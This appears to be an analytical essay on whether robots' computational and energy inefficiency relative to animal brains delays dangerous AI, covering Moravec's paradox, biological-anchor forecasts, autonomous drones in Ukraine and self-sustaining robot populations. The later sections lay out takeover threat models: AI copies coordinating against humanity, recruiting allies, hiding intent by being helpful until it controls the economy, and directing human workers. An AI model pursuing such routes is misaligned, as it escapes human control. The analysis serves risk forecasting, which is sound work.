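| Network | Parameters | Runs per second | FLOP/s | Equivalent in bee brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-body controller | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 |
| Fast policy | 80 million | 200 | 32 billion | 2.5 |
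| Slow vision-language network | 7 billion | about 8 | 112 billion | 9 |

Counting one token per run greatly underestimates the slow network's computation, because a single camera image usually takes up hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per run, the network would need about 34 trillion FLOP/s, roughly the computation of 2,600 bee brains.

These ratios compare different skills, since a bee can't make a bed. The right comparison for bed-making is a person, and the robot's 34 trillion FLOP/s is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for a human brain. By that measure, the robot might be no less efficient than a person, though it is slower and less reliable.

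Suppose an 80-million-parameter policy and a 62-billion-parameter model both put a block into a bowl 95% of the time. The larger one uses 775 times as much computation per token, so it is far less efficient at that task. But it may also understand a vague request, remember which drawer holds the medicine, and attempt chores that nobody trained it to do. Its developers gained those capabilities by using more computation, without first closing any part of the efficiency gap with animals. That weakens P3, the premise that dangerous machines need the gap closed, for any machine with access to enough computation.

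Large models are still a poor choice for fast movements because they can take too long to compute each command. To produce each token, the hardware has to read every parameter from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 62-billion-parameter model takes up 124 gigabytes, so even a system that reads 3,000 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 24 tokens per second for one robot. Jiqizhixin describes an attempt to have GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands per second. The model couldn't keep up, and the run lasted five seconds. Ordinary walking policies do the same job with far smaller networks.

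## Does evolution's head start predict what machines will find hard?

One argument that the efficiency gap will close slowly (P2) is that animals have had so long to get good at moving. The classic version comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, quoted in the critical essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec wrote that computers can fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that getting them to see and move around as well as a one-year-old is very hard and may be impossible.

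Moravec's explanation was that the sensing and moving parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning feels harder than walking only because people are new to reasoning and very good at walking. Moravec formed this opinion while working with robots. At Stanford he rebuilt a cart with a camera, which stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed its images, rolled forward one metre and stopped again, according to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026).

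### Erdil's argument

In December 2024 Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, turned this explanation into an argument about resources. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. If each fires 1 to 100 times per second and each firing is worth about one FLOP, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by the age of 30, so

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) × 10⁹ s = 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

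Because of the genome bottleneck, Erdil counts only this lifetime as training and credits evolution with shaping how the brain learns.

Erdil assumes that performance depends on computation, data and algorithms. The leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded a brain in computation, and they had trained on far more data than a person ever takes in. If their algorithms had been as good as the brain's, they would have been superhuman. They weren't, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. (It doesn't for all of them. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about the text.)

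Natural selection is slow, so Erdil expects the brain's best algorithms to be for skills that are old and that mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it gave an animal little advantage while the rest of its species was bad at it. Erdil therefore predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

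Erdil also suggests that large differences between people in a skill are a rough sign that evolution has optimized it less. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Mental arithmetic fits the pattern. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that the most gifted human calculators are perhaps 100 times faster than average, and computers overtook all of them long ago.

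A robot's failures are weaker evidence of inferior algorithms than a chatbot's are. The largest network in Figure's household robot performs about 3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s by the previous section's estimate, a third of the low end of Erdil's range for a brain. Much of the data for such robots also comes from video, which doesn't record touch. If one of them folds towels badly, it may need better algorithms, or only more computation and better data.

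The argument also assumes that long selection produces a design that is hard to match. Erdil concedes that evolution might have reached its best design early, in which case the extra time added nothing. An old design also isn't necessarily efficient. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes fuel for cells, is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to perfectly efficient. Neurons are ancient too, but by Yudkowsky's estimate the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows.

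### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Nobody has tested whether tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and look for a pattern. AI researchers instead draw on the tasks that interest them. They have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or tasks that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs, so the tasks they do discuss are mostly easy for one and hard for the other.

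This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers ignore 20 of the 25 tasks that are easy for both, and 20 of the 25 that are hard for both, the remaining 60 show a correlation of −0.67. The paradox would then look like a general rule, even though the full set of tasks doesn't support it.

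The essay also disputes that reasoning is a separate, easy skill. Moravec had praised programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs worked in closed worlds with fixed rules but failed elsewhere, because open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which is supposed to be one of the hard skills. If reasoning depends on the older skills, a machine may not be able to learn it without them.

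The essay's warning about robots matters most for P2. People who believe Moravec's paradox tend to assume that nothing dangerous will happen suddenly in robotics, which the essay calls false comfort. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning abruptly improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book.

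### The record to late 2026

Erdil's predicted order has held up well so far. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Around the same time, none of the language models that Artificial Analysis tested could get laundry into a simulated washing machine.

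This is strong evidence against the essay's claim that AI reasoning in open-ended research is "still very much unsolved", at least for mathematics. The complaint about selection is also weaker here, because djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them, not by how well they suited AI.

Other parts of the essay look better. It suggests that AI's reasoning may be limited in fields such as law because they lack a quick, accurate way to check answers. Mathematics has one, because a computer can check a formal proof. And many problems are hard for both people and machines. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and announced solutions or progress on 372 of them, leaving more than 90% that neither mathematicians nor the model had solved.

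Language models were already improving quickly at mathematics by late 2024, so someone could have made Erdil's prediction without a theory of evolution. Looking at old skills for which machines have plenty of practice material helps show whether evolution explains the order. The ages in this table are approximate.

| Skill | Age | What machines can learn from | Machines' record |
|---|---|---|---|
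| Seeing objects | Over 500 million years | Labelled photographs | Large jump around 2012 |
| Walking on four legs | Over 300 million years | Simulators | Reliable on flat ground, improving on rough ground |
| Precise handling with human hands | A few million years | Video without touch, costly robot recordings | 56% of chores in unfamiliar homes |
| Language | Perhaps a few hundred thousand years | Text from the internet | Fluent chatbots by the early 2020s |
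| Research mathematics | A few thousand years | Text and proofs that a computer can check | 32 major problems in six months of 2026 |

If age decided the order, vision would have come last, but machines made their breakthrough there first. They also walk more reliably than they handle objects, although walking is far older than the human grip. The third column fits the record better than the second. (Five hand-picked skills are not the test that the essay asks for, and recognizing objects in photographs is only part of what an animal's vision does.)

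Erdil's version holds up better here than Moravec's, because Erdil also predicts that AI will automate tasks earlier when it can train on much more data than a person sees. But then when AI masters a physical skill depends partly on when somebody supplies the missing data, and a forecaster can't work that out from the skill's age.

Despite his paradox, Moravec expected in 1998 that machines would match all human abilities within about half a century. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape and computers to a rising flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Conversation, which is part of social interaction, turned out to be easier for machines than he thought. According to Huxiu's account of a 2026 interview,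 Moravec said he hadn't expected neural networks to pass the Turing test so suddenly.

### Forecasting from the brain's hardware

Moravec's dates came from hardware. He used what forecasters now call a biological anchor, an estimate of the computation an animal or evolution used, taken as a guide to what a machine will need. Moravec started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement at about a million points ten times per second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

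1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that number and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. His 1988 book had put the figure at 10¹³. He then extrapolated from a century of falling computer prices and expected home computers to reach 10¹⁴ before 2030.

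The essayist Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast of 10¹³ operations per second for about $1,000 by the 2030s "remarkably accurate".

Moravec also attributed AI's slow progress to weak hardware. From 1960 to 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still typically ran at about one million instructions per second because research groups had to share small budgets. If that is right, the clumsiness of robots in those years is poor evidence that movement is intrinsically hard, since their computers had less power than an insect's brain.

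Having enough computing power doesn't by itself give a machine an animal's skills. Moravec valued a neuron at about 1,000 instructions per second, which puts a honeybee's 810,000 neurons at 810 million instructions per second. He reported that AI programs had 500 million by 1998 and that their power was doubling every year, so they would have passed the bee in 1999. At guicost's higher estimate for the bee, 13 billion FLOP/s, they would have passed it around 2003 (counting a FLOP as one instruction). Bee-Nav, which copies only one of the bee's skills, appeared in 2026. Roboticists couldn't have learned how bees find their way home just by having a bigger computer in 2003, and biologists were still working out parts of that in 2022.

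Moravec expected robots' skills to arrive some time after the hardware. In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, he predicted that by 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than robots.

### Cotra's anchors

Moravec's calculation covered only running a brain, and Cotra's 2020 report added training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods, then estimated when somebody could afford it. She weighed six estimates of the computation. Three of them depend on the "horizon", roughly how long a system has to act before it can learn whether it did well.

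| Anchor | Training computation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Everything a human brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ FLOP | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ FLOP | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome could encode | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Everything all animals' brains computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

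The estimates span 17 powers of ten. Cotra expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two to three years, and chips to become cheaper at a similar rate. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

AI developers passed the lowest anchor, 10²⁴ FLOP in a single training run, around 2023 without producing a machine that could do everything a 30-year-old can, according to Erdil (2025) in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Erdil concludes that the learning algorithm is missing, and tries to estimate how much computation it would take to find it. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ FLOP to find the brain's algorithm, and AI developers have so far used at most 10³⁰ in total. If developers are equally likely to find the algorithm at each of the 15 powers of ten in between, a thousandfold increase in computation by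 2030 would cover three of them, giving a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely.

### Do brains and machines spend computation in comparable ways?

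Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast human-level AI by comparing how much computation brains and machines use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers first supplied a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing the amounts only seems reasonable because nobody knows the details.

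One difference between brains and chips is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one, so some tasks should need much less computation on a chip. The bee study is consistent with this, since the small image classifier used far less computation per choice than the bee.

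Yudkowsky argues that to predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster would need to know how much computing power will be available, how knowledge of AI will grow, and how much computing power each level of knowledge requires. Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but nothing for the other two. Yudkowsky adds that if having enough hardware soon led to the right design, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

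Defenders of anchors answered that knowledge and hardware don't grow independently. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued in a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. Vanessa Kosoy suggested a more modest use for the method, which is to set an upper limit. If researchers usually find good algorithms soon after the hardware for them arrives, a machine will need at most as much computation as the brain. The bee doesn't fit this pattern well, since the hardware arrived more than twenty years before the algorithm. But far more people and money have gone into language models than into insect navigation, so the lag may be shorter where companies expect large profits.

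Computer chess shows that the importance of algorithms depends on whether the goal is to match an old level of play at lower cost or to reach a higher one. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped Cotra with the report, estimated that modern algorithms could win the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Better hardware had cut the cost of computation by a factor of far more than 1,000. But no realistic amount of hardware would have made the 1995 program play as well as one from 2015.

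### Why 2052 now looks too late

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that Cotra predicted most of the hard things well, including the growth in spending on data centres. The main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra expected each unit of computation to become about 1.3 times as effective every year, but in leading AI systems it became 3.0 times as effective. The amount of computation also grew about 3.6-fold per year, so the combined growth was 10.7-fold per year. Cotra's model had expected combined growth of 3.6-fold.

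A simplified calculation shows what this does to a date. In 2020 the largest training run, for GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's middle anchor is 10³³, so there are ten powers of ten to cover:

10 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 18 years, or 2038, and

10 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 10 years, or 2030.

Cotra's median was later than 2038 partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. John Crox made the correction properly by putting recent data into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, and also got 2030. The choice of anchor hardly matters by comparison. The original model gives almost the same date with only the human brain as an anchor and a horizon of hours to days as it does with all six anchors.

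Cotra based the rate of progress mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. The report assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because vision, language and motor control might each need their own advances. Cotra acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least research. Yudkowsky expected AI before 2052, which now looks right, but his main reason was that he expected researchers to find a new approach. Instead, the existing approach improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

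This error bears directly on P2. The forecast date was too late because the forecast underestimated how fast algorithmic progress, which means doing the same thing with fewer resources, can shrink an efficiency gap. Forecasts from biology can also be too early. One based on hardware alone would have predicted a robot bee more than twenty years too soon.

The threefold yearly gain, however, comes mostly from systems that work with text, and nobody has measured a comparable rate for movement. GEN-1 matched its predecessor in some tests with a tenth of the task-specific data, but that was one step by one company. Cotra's worry that motor control needs separate advances made the overall forecast too late, but it could still prove correct for robots. If a robot needs 1,000 times as much of some resource as an animal, the gap closes in about six years if the requirement falls threefold each year,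 and in about 26 years if it falls 1.3-fold each year, Cotra's original rate.

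## Which physical dangers would require animal-like efficiency?

Most physical dangers probably don't require animal-like efficiency, so how fast the gap closes matters only for those that do. A weapon can do its harm on a battery that lasts minutes. A general-purpose robot can charge from the mains and run its heaviest computation in a data centre. A self-sustaining robot population is a harder case, because every weakness in its robots adds to the work of repairing and replacing them.

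| | Single-purpose machine | General-purpose robot | Self-sustaining population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Enough to recognize one kind of target or road | Sight and some touch | The same, plus finding faults in machinery |
| Generality | Low | High | Very high, including unforeseen repairs |
| Endurance | Minutes to hours | Hours between charges | No end date for the population |
| Communications | May lose contact | Usually has a network | Has to maintain its own |
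| Numbers | From one to thousands | Probably millions, to matter to an economy | Probably millions |
| Effect of inefficiency | Limits range and small size | Raises the price | Can stop it, by adding to the work of upkeep |

### Weapons and other single-purpose machines

The International Committee of the Red Cross says autonomous weapons are "already a reality". Its paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) defines them much as the UN expert group does. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, based on more than a dozen interviews, reports that nobody yet has a single weapon that navigates, detects, selects and strikes without a pilot.

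Militaries have built autonomy into weapons for years, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) points out that these weapons operated only for limited times and in limited areas and environments. A weapon that defends one fixed place can meet the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon even if it can't navigate on its own.

The war in Ukraine is loosening those limits. In early June 2025 neither side was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By September 2026 both had used combat drones that recognize targets, navigate and guide themselves with AI, writes the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026). She thinks hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate on a battlefield within a few years. *How AI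 drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Experts still know of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026).

The efficiency gap has done little to prevent any of this, because inefficient machines can still be numerous. According to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, President Putin said in 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones in a year. That is about 4,100 a day. Most of the drones presumably had little autonomy, but once a developer has trained a policy, putting it on another drone costs only the hardware.

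When an enemy jams the radio link, a drone can no longer rely on a distant pilot or computer, so it has to do some computation on board. Jamming is a large part of why both armies want autonomy. If the drone weighs a kilogram or more, carrying its own processor shortens its flight by a minute or two.

People remain involved for reasons unrelated to energy use. Using a tenth of the energy wouldn't make these machines better at telling a soldier from a civilian, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage a target. Danylo Tsvok, who heads Ukraine's military AI centre, said in NDTV's *Ukraine Bets On Battlefield AI As The Race For Weapons Autonomy Intensifies* that the aim is to be efficient on the battlefield, not to reach "100% autonomy". According to Zelenskyy, land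 drones supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, including evacuations and supply runs, and one successful attack involved no human soldiers.

Efficiency affects how far a weapon can travel and how long it can operate. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. A small battery already limits area and duration to some extent. If drones became much more efficient, their batteries would limit them less, and legal limits on area and duration would matter more.

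States haven't agreed on a legal limit on autonomous weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025). But in November 2026 members of the UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that support or are open to binding rules.

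### General-purpose robots can plug in

A person's whole body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose a robot that works as fast as a person draws 500 watts and the servers behind it draw another 1,000, so that it uses 15 times as much power. Running around the clock for a year, it would use

1.5 kW × 8,760 hours = 13,140 kilowatt-hours,

which costs about $2,000 at 15 cents each. Human labour for the same hours at $20 an hour would cost $175,000. The electricity bill could therefore grow almost 90-fold before it matched the wages, which puts the slack on energy at about 1,300 times what a person uses. If the robot worked a third as fast, the slack would still be over 400. (This leaves out buying and repairing the robot, which would probably cost far more than the electricity.)

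Short battery life raises the price in a similar way. If a robot works for w hours and then charges for c hours, keeping one robot working at all times takes (w + c)/w robots, or 1.5 robots for two hours of work and one of charging. Swapping batteries means hardly any extra robots are needed, and an arm bolted to a factory floor needs no battery.

Most of a robot's computation can be done remotely. By the earlier estimates, the slow network in Figure's household robot does more than 99% of the computation, so moving it to a data centre would leave very little on board. The fast networks have to stay on the robot or very close by, because a robot can't wait for a distant server when a cup starts to slip. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays on automating physical labour, makes the same point about large models, but adds that a model running many times faster than a person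 might manage fine control too.

The series also estimates how much physical work needs a capable body. It takes the American economy, replaces the workers with robots and chips, and keeps only the industries needed to make more of both. Weighted by how many people do them, more than half of the tasks in those industries either disappear or could be done from a desk. Another 6% consist of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% of reading instruments or judging by eye. Only 33% need movement and dexterity.

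Half of that manual work takes place in factories, where mains power and a fast network are easy to provide. Outdoor work makes up 32% and maintenance and repair 18%, or about 11% and 6% of all the tasks. Battery life and lost connections would matter mostly in these two groups. The percentages depend on one analyst's classification, and the analyst admits to not grading the construction tasks one by one.

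Hands may matter less than they seem to. People farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers operated by a cable and provide almost no sense of touch. This suggests to the analyst that a capable enough controller could do such work with a crude gripper. But these people also have bodies that heal and last for decades, and the argument depends on the AI being as capable as a human remote worker.

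Expensive robots would take longer to spread through the economy, so they would become dangerous later. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Lee says that for most tasks a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, with a person setting the box of parts beside it. An efficiency gap can therefore delay the danger without preventing it, and anyone willing to pay more, such as a government, can have dangerous robots sooner.

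### A population of robots that keeps itself going

The robots in a self-sustaining population have to do more work than it takes to keep themselves running and replace themselves. If a robot works L hours before it wears out for good, needs r hours of repair work for every hour it works, and takes H hours of robot labour to replace, the population can sustain itself only if

L × (1 − r) > H.

H includes the robot's share of the labour in mines, chip plants and power stations. A robot might last 10,000 working hours, break down every 60 hours and take 2,000 hours of robot labour to replace. If each repair takes 6 hours of robot labour, r is 0.1 and the robot can supply the labour for 4.5 replacements in its lifetime. If each repair takes 54 hours because the repair robots are clumsy, r is 0.9. The robot can then supply the labour for only half a replacement, and the population shrinks however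 much electricity it has.

A factory owner today doesn't face this problem, because people repair the robots and suppliers make the parts. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers maintenance particularly hard to automate, because breakdowns are seldom routine and repairs often need dexterity in cramped places. In manufacturing, machines can cut, strip and crimp cables, but none can lay out a whole bundle of wiring from end to end, because cables flop about unpredictably. Robots contain plenty of wiring, so a robot population would have to automate this step or use designs that avoid it.

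Maintaining the energy supply matters more than how much energy the robots use. A million robots at 1.5 kilowatts each would need 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Doubling their efficiency would save half a reactor's output. But the robots would also have to maintain the reactor, the grid and the fuel supply, along with the factories and data centres, which might use far more power than the robots themselves. Cotra adds that a population growing for a long time would run out of easily obtained materials and have to cope with its own pollution, and perhaps with geomagnetic storms.

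Most of this depends on reliability and skill, which the efficiency gap doesn't measure, but sample efficiency matters when a fault has never occurred before. A robot can learn a common repair from a million recorded examples, and every other robot can copy the result. A new fault has no examples, and in a world without people nobody can demonstrate the repair. The robots would have to learn from a few attempts, as animals often do, or work out the repair by reasoning.

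Cotra and Lee disagree about how hard that would be. Cotra expects AI systems to be able to read the textbooks, do a new task badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that the textbooks contain enough. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Lee also suspects that robot hands made of steel and plastic may never match living hands, which heal when they are cut.

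### Harm without any robots

AI systems might not need efficient robots to be dangerous if they could act through people and existing machines. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI without a body could be dangerous because it could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money. As an analogy, he wrote that people should worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

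The argument doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people, because it rests on numbers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer could use the computers that trained it to run many copies:

copies running for a year = training computation / (FLOP/s per copy × seconds in a year).

With illustrative values of 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky, using Cotra's 2020 report, also arrived at several hundred million, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed 1,000 times as much computation, the number would fall to 300,000. Efficiency therefore matters here too, but it is the efficiency of software in a data centre, which has little to do with how well a robot walks.

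Karnofsky made the large assumption, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems would coordinate against humanity, and left the reasons for other essays. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he guessed that one of the main obstacles for AI systems could be coordinating with those at other companies. By then he worked at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and so had a large financial stake in an AI company.

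In the same interview, Karnofsky described a quieter way for AI to gain power, which is to be helpful and wait. People would put such a system in charge of more and more, and it would be too late to object once it had great abilities and controlled much of the economy. This route needs hardly any robots at the start, because people would keep doing the physical work and supply the robots later.

Existing machines also weaken P3. An AI that gained control of cars or drones could use fuel and batteries that someone else had already paid for, so it would have no efficiency problem to solve. It would be limited to the machines within reach, though, and *The industrial explosion* notes that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Robots may make some great harms much easier, even if others don't require them.

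### How strong a brake is human labour?

For now, AI depends on people for its electricity. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told Fortune (2026) that the energy crisis caused by data centres is really a labour crisis. The American power industry will need around 500,000 more workers by 2030, according to a Goldman Sachs report described in Fortune's *America's energy sector needs 500,000 more workers by 2030 thanks to AI* (2026). Many of the jobs take three to four years to learn. In 2024, 45,000 people started apprenticeships, but the industry needed 65,000 a year.

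An AI system that killed these workers, or lost their cooperation, would soon lose its power supply. How much this restrains AI depends on how many people it would need, and where. In their conversation, Cotra asks Lee about a future in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and only thousands of humans handle what is left. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Even if a robot does 99% of a job, someone has to be there for the other 1%. That is only 20 hours of a 2,000-hour work year, but if the job is at a mine in Chile, someone has to be nearby. The same is true of telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world.

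Better AI could reduce the need for skilled workers before robots can replace human labour. An apprentice who needs four years of training today might need much less with an expert AI giving instructions through an earpiece. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society in which people with cameras and earpieces did exactly as it told them, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. *The industrial explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous robot factories.

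Lee doesn't think people would put up with such an arrangement, and hopes they wouldn't. But AI's dependence on human labour restrains it only if workers can tell that something is wrong and are willing to stop. Grid workers who stopped would also cut power to their own homes, and in Karnofsky's waiting scenario they would see nothing wrong until late. So poor robots are a strong reason to forecast a later date for human extinction by AI, but a much weaker reason to forecast a later date for the loss of human control. For the same reason, Cotra warns against waiting for a self-sufficient AI population before adopting safety measures.

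### Where efficiency does set the limit

Efficiency can rule out a machine that has to be very small, work for a long time and do so alone. Take a robot of about a gram with a 0.3-gram battery. At the 0.9 million joules per kilogram of a good lithium battery, it carries 270 joules. At 2 watts, roughly what the flapping robot that landed on a sunflower needs to hover, the battery would last a little over two minutes. To last 30 days, the robot would have to average

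270 J / 2,592,000 s ≈ 0.0001 watts,

or 100 microwatts, which is about what a bee's brain may use. Nothing would be left for moving, sensing or communicating. Even the 2.7-milliwatt LENS chip, which only recognizes places, would drain the battery in 28 hours.

Relaxing any one of the three conditions removes the need for animal-like efficiency. A larger machine can carry more energy. Ukraine's Magura V7, a seven-metre boat under human control, can stay at sea for days, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. A small machine with a short task needs only a few minutes of power. A machine with support nearby can recharge at a base station or, as long as the connection holds, leave its computation to a larger computer.

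Stories about swarms of insect-sized machines that live in the wild for months usually assume all three conditions, and P3 holds in those cases. It would also hold for the smallest machines that Cotra considers possible, because they would need something close to the efficiency of living cells. These are microscopic devices like bacteria that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. But Cotra thinks very capable AI might invent such technology directly, without first making humanoid robots cheap and durable. The slow improvement of today's robots would then be a poor guide to when it might arrive, and the speed of scientific research would matter more.

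## How many years should the gap add to forecasts?

An efficiency gap delays a machine by an amount that depends on how large the gap is, how much inefficiency the machine can afford, and how fast the gap closes. If G is the gap, S is the slack, and T is the time in which the gap halves, then

delay = T × log₂(G/S),

and the delay is zero when S is at least as large as G. The logarithm counts how many times the gap has to halve before the machine becomes useful.

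A lightweight drone chip uses 700 times as much power as a bee's brain. If G equals this ratio and the gap halves every two years, a machine with no slack (S = 1) is delayed by 9.5 halvings, or about 19 years. With 100-fold slack, only a sevenfold gap remains, which takes 2.8 halvings, or a little under six years. With 700-fold slack, there is no delay.

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in G or S changes the answer by only 3.3 halvings, or 6.6 years at this pace, but that is still a lot for a forecast. If a bee's brain runs on 100 microwatts, the gap for the TX2 processor is 75,000 and the delay without slack is 32 years. So uncertainty about how much power an insect's brain uses can by itself change the delay by about 13 years.

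### How fast does the gap halve?

Two years is the traditional pace of Moore's law, and it is only an assumption here. The energy a robot's computer uses on a task is

energy per task = operations per task × energy per operation.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a task takes, and better chips reduce the energy each operation uses. The energy per task is the product of these two numbers, so if each halved every two years, the energy per task would halve every year.

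The best measured rates are for algorithms. The table applies the rates for leading AI systems and image classifiers to the 700-fold gap, along with Cotra's lower expectation from 2020 and two assumed rates.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | T | Delay with no slack | Delay with 100-fold slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0-fold | Leading AI systems | 0.6 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 1.7-fold | Image classifiers | 1.3 years | 13 years | 4 years |
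| 1.4-fold | Assumed | 2 years | 19 years | 6 years |
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's expectation in 2020 | 2.6 years | 25 years | 7 years |
| 1.05-fold | Assumed, for slow hardware such as batteries | 14 years | 134 years | 40 years |

None of these rates comes from robots, and the measured ones cover the computation for training a network more than the computation for running it. A robot's controller might improve faster or more slowly. The table mainly shows that the choice of T matters more than almost anything else. The delay without slack differs by 19 years between the top row and the fourth.

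A small gap in hardware that improves slowly can last longer than a large gap in computing. Batteries would take 26 years to close their roughly 3.6-fold gap with sugar if they improved by 5% a year, while the 700-fold gap in computing would close in about 19 years if it halved every two years.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula works only if the machine already has the skill and just needs it to become cheaper. Machines still lack some skills. In Artificial Analysis' simulated tests, for example, no language model got any laundry into the washing machine, and giving a model ten times the computation wouldn't necessarily have helped. If a machine can't yet do a task at any price, G is undefined and the formula can't give a date. A forecaster who enters the cost of a failed attempt will still get a precise number of years, which could mislead because the skill may need a new idea.

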